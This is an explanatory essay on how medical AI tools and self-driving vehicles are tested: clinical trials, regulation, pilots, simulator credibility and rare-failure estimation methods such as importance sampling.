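A retrospective test runs the product on stored data and can be very large. In *The Value of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening with the EyeArt System*, Bhaskaranand, Ramachandra and colleagues (2019) used 850,908 images from 101,710 clinic visits to test a program that detects diabetic eye disease. But nobody acts on the output of a retrospective test. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) gave an AI system the earlier mammograms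 of 429 women whose breast cancer was found between screenings. Such a test can show that the software would have marked a tumour, but not whether a radiologist would have accepted the finding.

A pilot puts the product into real use, often without a comparison group. It can show that a service runs smoothly, but not that it is safer than what it replaces.

### IDx-DR: measuring accuracy in the clinic

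In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. It examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. The trial behind that decision enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care clinics (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*).

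Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. The software then reported whether the patient had more than mild disease. Specialist photographers imaged the same eyes with better equipment, and expert readers graded those images without knowing the software's results. The maker paid for the trial, but an outside firm locked the software before the first patient and denied the maker access to it until the data were final.

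The software found 173 of the 198 patients with the disease (a sensitivity of 87%) and cleared 556 of the 621 without it (a specificity of 90%). The company had discussed targets of 85% and 82.5% with the FDA, but the formal test was only whether sensitivity exceeded 75%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 82% to 91%, so the true figure could be below 85%. Another 40 patients had no completed expert grading. If the software was wrong about all of them, its sensitivity was 81%.

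An almost identical version of the software had found 97% of cases in a laboratory test on stored images. Abràmoff and colleagues expected it to find fewer in the trial. In the laboratory, the experts had graded the same limited photographs that the software was given, while in the trial they had wider, three-dimensional views. The novices' photographs in the trial were also worse, and the patients were less carefully selected. A regulator who had seen only the laboratory result would have expected the software to miss 3% of cases, but it missed 13% in the trial.

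The trial did not follow patients to see whether they kept their sight. It also did not compare the software with doctors, though Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which eye specialists found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases. The software detects only one disease. Eleven patients had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and six of them would not have received a referral.

Accuracy trials like this are small enough to repeat. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new trial that the maker ran at eight clinics in 2023 for an improved version with a cheaper, handheld camera. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) report in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* that a competitor completed three such trials, with more than 1,200 patients in total.

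### MASAI and the non-inferiority margin

Researchers need a comparison group, preferably one chosen at random, to find out whether a product changes what happens to patients. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, an AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest.

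Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, including in ways nobody has measured. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a large German study that did not use random assignment. Radiologists chose which examinations to read with AI, so the researchers had to try to adjust for differences between the groups.

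MASAI's investigators checked early that the AI was not causing cancers to be missed. Among the first 80,033 women, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that over the whole trial, AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers and cut the radiologists' reading by 44%. But finding more cancers does not necessarily help, because some would never have made the woman ill. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings after a clear mammogram.

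*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio, 0.65 to 1.18, includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

The trial's purpose was to show non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a stated margin. Researchers need a margin because no trial can prove that two methods are exactly equal. MASAI's margin was 20%:

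highest acceptable rate = 1.76 × 1.20 = 2.11 interval cancers per 1,000 women

AI-supported screening passed because the top of the confidence interval, 1.18, was below the margin of 1.20. An increase at the margin would mean 35 extra interval cancers for every 100,000 women screened. The result rules out an increase that large, but 32 extra cancers rem, just about, possible. Whether 35 would be acceptable in exchange for nearly halving the radiologists' work is a value judgement, so the investigators had to make it before they saw the data.

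The trial also passed by a smaller margin than the favourable ratio suggests. If both groups had had the same rate, the confidence interval would have extended to about 1.35 and the trial would have failed. Because there were so few interval cancers, a system exactly as good as two radiologists would have had less than a one in four chance of passing.

A badly run non-inferiority trial can make a poor product look adequate. If the radiologists in the MASAI trial had ignored the AI and read every mammogram as usual, the two groups would have had similar results however poor the software was. This does not seem to have happened, since AI-supported screening found 81% of cancers and standard screening found 74%.

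Showing whether AI-supported screening prevents deaths would take far more women and many more years than MASAI had. The trial also tested only one version of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that a later version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the version MASAI used. The later version is probably better, but using it would also change which mammograms get a second reader.

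### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's own organs and can kill within days. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical record software, released a model that estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when it is high. Hundreds of American hospitals used the model without FDA review. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan, who had no part in building the model, published a test of it on patients whose data had not been used to train it. This kind of test is called an external validation.

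In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Michigan researchers tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis. They measured how often the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without. The result was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing and the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all stays.

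One likely reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so some alerts would have given doctors no new information.

A model's performance in one hospital system may not carry over to others. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the same measure ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 across several external validations. The Michigan study also could not show whether the alerts saved lives. That depends on more than accuracy, since a highly accurate alert saves nobody if the doctor is already treating the patient, and a mediocre one might still help in an understaffed ward.

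Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital system can adjust to its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92, so this time the maker's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, held up. But when it was set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The alert threshold needed to catch 60% ranged from 14 to 37, so a threshold that suits one hospital could be badly wrong for another.

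Even the 60% figure leaves out some patients. Epic advises ignoring scores from the first hour if there is no blood count yet, and Wong and colleagues excluded patients who already had sepsis by then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught 42% of cases there. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version of the model.

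### What device regulators require

American law does not require a trial for most medical devices. A company can usually get clearance by showing its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and for software the FDA often accepts a test on stored images. The highest-risk devices need full approval, which normally requires clinical trials. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can use a third route, De Novo. The retinal software IDx-DR took that route in 2018, and a later product, EyeArt, was cleared in 2020 after a trial of its own, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. The FDA's De Novo decision had required clinical performance data for later retinal software of this kind.

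In the EU, every medical device needs a clinical evaluation, and the manufacturer must justify how much clinical evidence is enough. A notified body reviews that justification for all but the lowest-risk devices. Trials are compulsory only for implants and devices in the highest risk class, with exceptions. A maker of diagnostic software can often rely on published studies, including studies of an equivalent device.

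Most AI devices reach the market without a prospective study. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Eric Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that 126 of 130 devices authorised by the FDA had only retrospective studies when the companies applied. *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues, 2024) found that, of 521 authorisations, 148 had prospective evidence, including 22 with a randomised trial, and 226 had no published clinical validation. The higher share of prospective evidence in the later count may not reflect a real improvement, because the two teams classified studies differently.

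Trials of generative AI are harder to specify. IDx-DR gives one of a few possible answers, and an expert can say whether it is right. A chatbot for people with depression has no fixed set of answers, and a harmful one might come only after an hour of conversation. The FDA's advisers discussed generative AI mental health devices in November 2025, when the agency had not authorised any. The agency's August 2026 discussion paper did not settle how to specify a trial for them.

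### Harms too rare for a trial

Under the zero-failure rule, excluding a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 patients with 95% confidence requires about 30,000 patients without a case. The main analysis of IDx-DR included 819 patients, enough to exclude only harms more common than about 1 in 270. MASAI's AI group included about 53,000 women, enough to exclude a 1-in-10,000 harm if none of them suffered it and doctors would have recognised it.

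Many harms also happen without the product, so a trial will record some even if the product is harmless. Suppose 10 in 10,000 patients would have a stroke anyway and a device causes one more. A trial would need about 1.6 million patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

An average can also hide the harm. A screening tool might miss every case of one rare type of breast cancer but find 80% of all other cases, while radiologists find 74% of every type. In a trial of 50,000 women, 400 might have cancer, including two with the rare type. The tool would find 318 cancers and radiologists 296. The tool would miss both rare cases, but radiologists would also miss both 7% of the time. If the trial examined 20 rare types, a result this unlucky would be likely for at least one of them even if the tool had no blind spot. The trial would therefore count as a success, and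 nobody would have good reason to suspect the fault.

A retrospective test works better than a trial for checking whether an AI tool misses a rare type of breast cancer. Hospitals could pool stored mammograms from 30 women known to have had that type. If the tool missed all 30, the fault would be obvious within an afternoon. Simulated patients might also work, if someone can show that they are realistic enough. Either method requires somebody to think of the rare type beforehand.

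Rejecting the tool because of this fault would protect one or two women in 50,000 but leave more than 20 others with undetected cancers. The regulator can often avoid this trade-off by requiring a radiologist to read every mammogram too, as in MASAI, because the radiologist may catch cancers the tool misses.

### Road pilots

Car companies use the word "trial" more loosely. In Britain, a "trial" of an automated car has a safety driver ready to take over, while a "pilot" runs without one. Neither term implies a comparison group or a standard for success set in advance.

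A self-driving car company usually removes the driver in stages. It tests on a closed track, then on public roads with a safety driver, then carries only employees with no driver, and finally carries the public. Each stage could be a proper trial. The protocol would specify the software version, the streets, the number of miles and a limit on how often the safety driver had to prevent a crash. People outside the company would judge which takeovers had prevented a crash.

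A small trial fleet would prove little about safety. Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September 2026, with a licensed driver in every car. Transport for London, the city's transport authority, approved up to 15 cars for a year, according to Nordqvist (2026), in *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London*. If all 15 drove 50,000 miles each, they would cover 750,000 miles. If the drivers never had to prevent an injury over that distance, the 95% upper limit on the software's rate of injury crashes would be one per 250,000 miles. That is about the rate for human drivers in the American cities where Waymo operates, so a perfect year would only just suggest that the software was no worse than those drivers.

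Testing driverless cars for non-inferiority would take much longer. With MASAI's 20% margin, a trial would need to record about 240 injury crashes to give a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers an 80% chance of passing. At the same American rate, that would take about 63 million miles of driving, or more than 80 years for 15 cars.

The British government opened applications for pilot schemes for self-driving vehicles without safety drivers on 22 May 2026. The schemes are meant to gather "real-world evidence" on how the vehicles handle busy streets and carry passengers, according to the government's *Passengers one step closer to booking taxi and bus-style self-driving vehicles* (2026). This evidence has been slow to arrive in London, where no operator had completed even the first stage of the driverless permit by early September, according to Popa (2026) in *Why London's first robotaxi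 still has a driver in the seat*. Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*, blamed technical problems and local politics for the delay.

To get permission, an applicant has to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Under the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), officials audit the company's processes, assess its safety case and run their own spot tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads. Companies that carry passengers then have to record:

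- collisions, injuries, fires and failures of critical parts, which they report within 24 hours
- near misses that could reasonably have led to a collision or injury, also within 24 hours
- traffic offences and failures to reach a safe stop
- miles travelled, including those with nobody on board.

Analysts can use the mileage to calculate a crash rate, which the American federal reports do not allow. Companies must also tell officials about certain software changes in advance, so analysts should be able to match crashes to software versions. But the scheme does not require a comparison group or set a crash rate that a pilot must meet.

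Uber could supply a comparison group fairly cheaply. Its app may already match London customers with either a Wayve car or an ordinary one. If the app chose at random among the cars that could serve each trip, both groups would drive the same kinds of trips at the same times of day, which a benchmark from police records can't guarantee. Crashes would still be too rare to compare, but hard braking and near misses might be common enough.

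A local comparison matters because much of the existing evidence comes from elsewhere. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee was "unconvinced" that safety results from American cities would carry over to London's more complex roads. Waymo's record abroad is not a substitute for a local pilot, but it is some reason to expect the pilot to be safe, just as IDx-DR's laboratory result was a reason to expect an accurate clinic test.

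### Bystanders who have not agreed to take part

Every participant in the IDx-DR trial gave written consent, but a company operating an automated car has no practical way to get consent from a cyclist riding beside it.

Research ethics allows some studies without consent. Wong and colleagues did not have to ask the sepsis patients for consent, because the study used existing records and posed minimal risk. American research rules define minimal risk as risk no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life. Those rules do not generally cover a car company's road tests, but the principle suggests that a pilot should expose bystanders to no more danger than the ordinary traffic it replaces.

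The difficulty is that a company runs a pilot partly because nobody yet knows how dangerous the cars are. It can keep the safety driver until track tests and supervised driving give good reason to think the limit will hold. It can also keep the fleet small in case those results are misleading, because a small fleet drives fewer miles and even a dangerous fleet is unlikely to have a fatal crash in its first million.

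Society already lets learner drivers practise around people who never agreed to it. That precedent supports supervised testing of automated cars, since a learner in Britain needs an experienced driver in the next seat, but it supports driverless pilots less well. Cars in a fleet also share software, so one fault can put all of them in the same danger, whereas a learner's mistakes are the learner's own.

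Public authorities can give permission on behalf of residents, though this is a weaker protection than consent because individuals cannot refuse. In Britain, even that permission is not always required. Companies need no permit to test with a safety driver under the government's code of practice, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Vehicles Trialling*. The London Assembly Transport Committee notes that Transport for London (TfL) has no say over such tests. TfL can block a driverless taxi service, because passenger permits for taxi-like services require consent from the local licensing authority, which in London is TfL. A driverless delivery van would need national permission but not TfL's consent, although it would be just as dangerous to a cyclist.

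## When a simulation result counts as evidence

In a simulator, the taxi company can make a pedestrian step out in front of its car thousands of times without endangering anyone. It could run overnight the 3,000 failure-free tests it needs to claim that its emergency brake fails on at most one in 1,000 such occasions. That claim would apply to the simulated car. The tests are evidence about the real car only to the extent that the simulator is credible, meaning that someone has shown it predicts the real system well enough for a stated use.

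### Credibility and realism

A simulator can be credible without looking realistic. For example, engineers can check a one-line formula for stopping distance against real brakes, then use it to work out how far ahead a car must detect obstacles at 30 mph. A simulator with photorealistic streets is useless for that question if its simulated tyres grip wet roads better than real ones do. It might still help to show whether the cameras recognise a cyclist at dusk, which the formula cannot do.

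Verification means checking that the computer solves the model's equations correctly. A simulator that updates ten times a second moves a car travelling at 30 mph by 1.3 metres at each step, so an engineer might halve the time step and see whether the stopping distance changes. Validation means comparing the predictions with reality. A simulator can pass verification and still fail validation if its equations don't describe the real world accurately.

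Some uncertainty always remains about conditions in which nobody has compared the simulation with the real world. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a review of 235 studies, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) point out that running more simulations reduces random error but not errors in the model. They also distinguish false alarms, which waste engineers' time, from false confidence, when a car passes in simulation but would fail on the road.

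### A credibility assessment, step by step

The best-developed procedure comes from medicine. In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published V&V 40, a standard for computer models of medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built on it in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). Lenz (2022), writing about the draft guidance, noted that the FDA had found that applications "often lack a clear rationale for why models can be considered credible". The same procedure would work for the taxi's emergency brake.

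The company first states the question and how the simulator will help answer it. It might ask whether release 4.2 stops in time for an adult who steps out from behind a parked car, in daylight, on a dry road, at up to 30 mph. It plans to test 100 combinations of speed and distance on a track and thousands more in simulation.

Next, the company rates the risk of relying on the model. V&V 40 combines the model's influence on the decision with the harm a wrong decision could cause. If the company uses the simulator only to choose situations for the track, an error mostly wastes track time. If simulated passes replace track tests, the same error could kill someone. The standard has no universal pass mark, so users set goals for 13 factors, such as the quality of the software and the range of validation tests, with stricter goals for riskier uses.

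The company then chooses its validation tests, ideally before it sees any results. It can't validate the model on data used to develop it. If engineers adjusted the simulated tyres until the simulator matched 50 recorded stops, matching those stops is no evidence that it will predict the next one.

After running the tests, the company measures how much the simulated and real results differ. Small differences matter most when the outcome is close. Suppose the simulated car brakes at 7 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.3 seconds. From 30 mph it stops in 16.9 metres, just short of a pedestrian 17.5 metres away. If the real delay is 0.4 seconds, the real car hits the pedestrian at about 7 mph. With the pedestrian 40 metres away, the car would stop in time despite the error. The company could allow for such errors by counting a simulated stop as a pass only if the car has at least two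 metres to spare.

The company limits its conclusions to the conditions it has validated. Track tests at 20 and 30 mph are good evidence about braking at 25 mph, because braking distance changes smoothly with speed. They are no evidence about performance in rain, and only weak evidence about whether the cameras would recognise a child.

The FDA's guidance covers models based on physics or known mechanisms. It does not apply to standalone machine learning models, according to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*. A carmaker that borrowed the procedure could therefore follow it closely when simulating tyres and brakes, but would have less guidance for traffic simulated by a model trained on recordings.

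### The new rules for cars

Once UN Regulation No. 185 is in force, approval will depend on virtual testing tools meeting "strict credibility criteria", according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). According to London's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, the draft of the companion global regulation requires manufacturers to document each simulator's purpose, limits, assumptions, sources of uncertainty and numerical error, and to explain any discrepancy between simulated and real results. The draft sets no minimum level of fidelity, but expects quality in proportion to the risk.

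Authorities can demand demonstrations, audits or further tests if they doubt the evidence, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). They must also judge whether virtual, track and road tests together cover enough of the operating conditions. Foretellix, which sells testing software, interprets this in its post *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* to mean that a manufacturer must justify a gap in one kind of testing or fill it with another. An authority's assessor may also run simulations, though under the European Commission's *Proposal to explain 8.3.3.1. of the draft UN Regulation* (2026) these are expected to stay within what the simulator can do.

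Much of this depends on what manufacturers report about themselves. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) criticises five existing approaches to credibility, including the EU's rules for driverless vehicles, for relying on self-reporting, and considers this a serious weakness when an outside supplier provides the model. London's employer, rFpro, is such a supplier. London writes that the company has "fully validated" its simulated lighting, fog and cloud against theoretical data. By the definitions above, that is closer to verification, because nobody has compared the simulated fog with a real foggy street. The company did test its camera model against experimental data as well.

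Random physical tests are one way to check simulated results. Euro NCAP (2025), which publishes safety ratings for new cars, lets manufacturers submit simulated results for a grid of crash-avoidance tests. It then picks some tests from the grid at random, runs them with a real car and compares the results. If 10% of a manufacturer's simulated results were wrong, 20 random checks would have an 88% chance of catching at least one. If only 1% were wrong, the chance would be 18%, so random checks are much better at detecting a generally poor simulator than one with a rare but dangerous flaw.

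Authorities now have an international standard for judging the simulator as a whole. ISO (2026) published ISO/PAS 34506 on 7 October, and its developers announced it in November. It provides for qualification at three levels, according to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*:

- how well the simulation environment performs
- how its makers developed it
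- how people use it.

A good simulator used carelessly could therefore fail at the third level. The standard does not cover individual models of sensors or vehicle dynamics, or the performance of the driving system, so a company with a qualified simulator still has to show that its tyre model is sound and that its taxi is safe.

The UN forum is also considering wider use of virtual testing in vehicle approval. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the group working on this still had to agree on how to treat uncertainty, what safety margins to require and how to define levels of credibility.

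### VICTRE: a trial without patients

FDA scientists (Badano et al., 2018) tested whether a simulation could reproduce a whole clinical trial. The trial had compared ordinary digital mammograms with tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a three-dimensional image. For the simulated version, called VICTRE, they generated 2,986 virtual patients, put artificial tumours in some of them and calculated how X-rays would pass through each breast. Computer programs, instead of radiologists, read the images.

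The researchers measured how often readers scored a case with a lesion above one without. Tomosynthesis raised this by 0.059 overall in the simulation. The results for the two types of lesion were as follows, with standard errors in brackets:

| Lesion | Change in simulation | Change in clinical trial |
|---|---|---|
| Masses | +0.090 (0.008) | +0.065 (0.017) |
| Clusters of calcium deposits | +0.027 (0.004) | −0.047 (0.032) |

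Tomosynthesis did better with masses than with calcium deposits in both trials, so Badano and colleagues called the trials consistent. That is fair if the question is which lesions benefit more. But the two trials' results for calcium deposits go in opposite directions and differ by 2.3 standard errors, more than chance would usually produce. A regulator deciding whether tomosynthesis could replace mammograms for finding calcium deposits would have had good reason not to rely on the simulation alone.

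The simulation's standard error for calcium deposits is an eighth of the clinical trial's, but that figure reflects only chance variation among virtual patients and readers. It does not account for the possibility that the programs read images differently from radiologists.

### Waymo's reconstructed crashes

Waymo used simulation to test whether its system would have prevented deaths. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain* (Scanlon et al., 2021) reconstructed 72 fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, then simulated them again with Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers.

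In 52 simulations, the software replaced the driver who had started the conflict, for example by running a red light, and it avoided every crash. In another 39, it replaced the driver who had to respond to somebody else's mistake. It avoided 32 of those crashes and made four less severe. The other three, in which another vehicle hit the car from behind, did not change.

The first result is impressive but not surprising, since software that obeys speed limits and red lights will not repeat crashes that began with somebody ignoring them. The second depends more on the simulator, because noticing the other vehicle a fraction of a second earlier or later could change the outcome. It also needs to be compared with how a human would do. In 2022 Scanlon and colleagues simulated 16 of the crashes with a model of an always-attentive human driver. The model avoided 10 and Waymo's software avoided 12,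 so much of the software's advantage over the original drivers may come from paying attention.

Nobody can restage the fatal crashes to validate these results, but Waymo's later driving provides a partial check. Its taxis had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers, which is consistent with the simulations, though the data come from newer software, other cities and mostly less serious crashes. The reconstructions also include only crashes that human drivers had, so a system could avoid all 72 and still cause new kinds of crash. A Cruise car, for example, drove off with a pedestrian trapped underneath.

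### Why the comparison is hardest for crashes

A simple inequality shows how much the taxi company's 3,000 simulated tests depend on validation:

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + rate of false confidence

The rate of false confidence is the share of tests that the car passes in simulation but would fail in reality. Suppose the company repeats 100 of the tests on a track and finds no such case. By the 3/t rule, the rate could still be as high as 3%, which is 30 times the failure rate the company wants to claim. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, the company would need more than 3,000 track tests, which would be enough to support its claim without the simulator.

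Simulated and real tests can disagree much more often than one time in 1,000. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont and colleagues (2020) repeated simulated pedestrian tests on a track with a real automated car. The car behaved safely in 93.3% of the tests it had passed in simulation and unsafely in 62.5% of those it had failed. The false confidence rate among simulated passes was therefore about one in 15. They ran few tests, and because they deliberately included difficult ones, the rate in ordinary encounters is probably lower. It would have to be far lower to support the taxi company's claim.

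When engineers understand the physics, they can avoid relying on the inequality by comparing distances instead of passes and failures, as in the braking example. If 100 real stops all end within half a metre of the simulated ones, a simulated stop with two metres to spare is very likely to be safe. This doesn't work for perception, because a car whose camera system misses a pedestrian doesn't brake at all, rather than stopping half a metre late.

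Fatal crashes are so rare that there is little real-world data to compare with a simulator's results. Even if a simulator predicted ordinary driving perfectly, its predictions about fatal crashes, the events that matter most, might never be tested.

### Parts, recordings and learned simulators

Engineers can validate the parts of a simulation separately, without waiting for a crash, by measuring tyres on a wet track and putting real sensors in chambers that produce artificial rain and fog. But Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that a simulation built from accurate parts may still be inaccurate, because delays, shared errors and feedback affect how the parts interact. Heavy rain, for example, can blur the camera image and lengthen the braking distance at the same time. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes that a claim should be no stronger than the weakest evidence it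 needs. Under that rule, an excellent brake model would not compensate for an unvalidated camera model.

Another way to check a simulator is to replay real near misses, which are as close to crashes as most recordings get. If the simulator runs the same software through a recorded near miss with a cyclist, and the simulated car passes the cyclist at the same distance as the real one did, that is good evidence that the simulator is accurate in near-crash conditions. Testing new software this way is harder. If the new software brakes earlier than the old version did, the recorded images no longer show what the car's cameras would see, and the simulator has to generate both the view and the cyclist's reaction.

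A statistical method avoids having to trust the simulator completely. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite a system called Sim2Val, which pairs some real tests with simulated ones and uses the pairs to correct the simulated average. In its simplest form:

corrected estimate = average of real tests + (average of all simulations − average of paired simulations)

A company testing a driving system can run the same tests on the road and in simulation, then use the average difference between the results to correct a much larger set of simulations. This correction removes the error from a simulator that is consistently too optimistic. If the real and simulated results have a correlation of 0.9 and the same variance, the company needs only about a fifth as many real tests to get the same precision as it would from real tests alone. This could work well for common events such as hard braking. For fatal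 crashes, the paired tests would contain none, so the company couldn't check how well the real and simulated results agree.

Learned simulators, which generate traffic or camera images after training on recorded driving, can produce more lifelike scenes than engineers could build by hand. But the recordings contain few crashes, so the simulators have little data on the events where accuracy matters most. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that a driving system can respond differently to real and synthetic images that look alike, so lifelike images alone don't show that a simulation is accurate. In their review, 107 studies measured how well simulated sensing or perception matched a reference, while only 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions.

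A company could test a learned simulator by withholding real crashes from its training data and checking whether the simulator can reproduce them. Waymo has had about 183 injury crashes it could use for this, but a company seeking its first approval would have few or none.

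## Finding and counting rare failures in simulation

Even a credible simulator will rarely produce a fatal crash if it imitates ordinary traffic. The taxi company would need roughly 100 fatal crashes to estimate their rate with a standard error of 10%. At its claimed rate of one per 100 million miles, that would mean simulating about 10 billion miles. Engineers therefore make danger more common in simulation than on the road. They do this either to find failures or to estimate how often failures occur, and people often confuse these two goals.

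Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* lists three goals, which are to find any failure, to find the most likely failure, and to estimate the probability of failure. Only the third supports a claim about a failure rate. A search that makes a simulated taxi crash in 90% of its runs may show only that the search is effective at causing crashes. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) points out that testers can almost always reach a failure somehow, for example by making an oncoming car swerve into the taxi's lane at the last moment.

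### Importance sampling

Suppose a taxi crashes on one simulated trip in a million. Plain Monte Carlo simulation draws trips at random, as they would occur in real traffic, and counts the crashes. The relative standard error of the estimated crash rate is about 1/√(number of crashes), so reducing it to 10% requires about 100 crashes, or about 100 million trips.

Importance sampling draws trips from altered traffic in which danger is common, then corrects the count. Let x stand for everything random in a trip, such as when each pedestrian steps out. Let p(x) be its probability in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the altered traffic, and let f(x) be 1 if the taxi crashes and 0 if it does not. Then:

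crash probability = Σ p(x) f(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × f(x)

The two sums are equal because q(x) cancels. The right-hand sum is the average of [p(x) / q(x)] × f(x) over trips drawn from the altered traffic. Engineers can therefore simulate the altered traffic and give each crash a weight of p(x)/q(x). If a pedestrian steps out on one trip in 10,000 in reality but on every second trip in the simulation, a crash with that pedestrian counts as 1/5,000 of a crash.

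Suppose the altered traffic makes the taxi crash on one trip in ten, and every crash has the same weight. That weight must be 10^-5, because 1/10 × 10^-5 gives the true crash probability of 10^-6. The only remaining uncertainty is in the share of trips that end in a crash. After n trips, the relative standard error of that share is √(0.9 / (0.1n)), or √(9/n), which is 10% when n is 900. So 900 trips give the same precision as 100 million trips in unaltered traffic.

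In practice the weights vary, and a few crashes with large weights can dominate the estimate. The ideal q would produce only crashes, each in proportion to its real probability, but constructing it would require already knowing the crash probability being estimated. Engineers can approximate it with the cross-entropy method, which *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes as a systematic way to adapt q over several rounds of simulation.

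### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. Engineers choose a measure of danger, such as the gap between a taxi and a pedestrian, and set levels that run from harmless to a collision. They simulate ordinary traffic, copy the trips that reach the first level, and continue each copy with new random events. They repeat this at each level until some trips end in a collision. If a collision is the sixth level and one trip in ten reaches the next level at each stage, the probability of a collision is (1/10)^6, or one in a million.

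Under ideal conditions, reaching a 10% error takes about 5,400 trips at each level, or 32,400 in all. That is more than the 900 in the importance sampling example, but splitting doesn't require anyone to design q. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) traces the splitting method to the 1950s, when Kahn and Harris used it to study particle transmission.

Splitting works best when danger builds gradually, as when a car skids towards a pedestrian. It helps much less if the cameras suddenly fail to recognise someone, because the trip may look safe until just before the collision.

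### Training the traffic to cause crashes

Choosing q by hand is impractical when many vehicles each make a decision ten times a second. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to choose it. Their simulated vehicles normally drive as people did in recorded trips. At each moment, a formula identifies the vehicle best placed to cause a crash and the manoeuvre most likely to cause one. The network sets the probability that this vehicle makes that manoeuvre, and the other vehicles drive normally.

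The network learned by trial and error guided by a numerical reward, a method called reinforcement learning. The reward depended on the statistical error of the final estimate, so crashes that did not improve the estimate earned no reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning made little progress because almost every moment of driving is uneventful. The "dense" version deletes the uneventful moments and joins the rest. On a simulated two-lane highway, it skipped 99.78% of the time steps.

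For 400-metre trips on that highway, plain simulation needed 190 million trips to estimate the crash rate to within 30%. The trained traffic needed 91,000, about 2,100 times fewer, and its weighted crash rate matched the one from plain simulation. Across seven highway set-ups, the trained traffic reduced the number of trips needed by a factor of about 940 to 2,300.

The trained traffic caused a crash on about one trip in 300, compared with one in 6 million in ordinary traffic. If every crash had had the same weight, about 9,400 trips would have been enough. Because the weights varied, the test needed about ten times as many, which was still far fewer than ordinary traffic would have required.

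The paper also reports a 100,000-fold reduction in the number of tests needed, from a different experiment in which a real car drove around two test tracks among virtual vehicles. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 and 117 tests instead of more than 20 million. To keep the number of laps manageable, the researchers used a simpler traffic model than in the highway simulations. The car received the virtual vehicles' positions by radio, so the tests did not show whether its own sensors could detect other vehicles.

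A thousandfold reduction would cut the taxi company's 10 billion simulated miles to 10 million, which is practical to run. The result would still be only as accurate as the simulator and the traffic model.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

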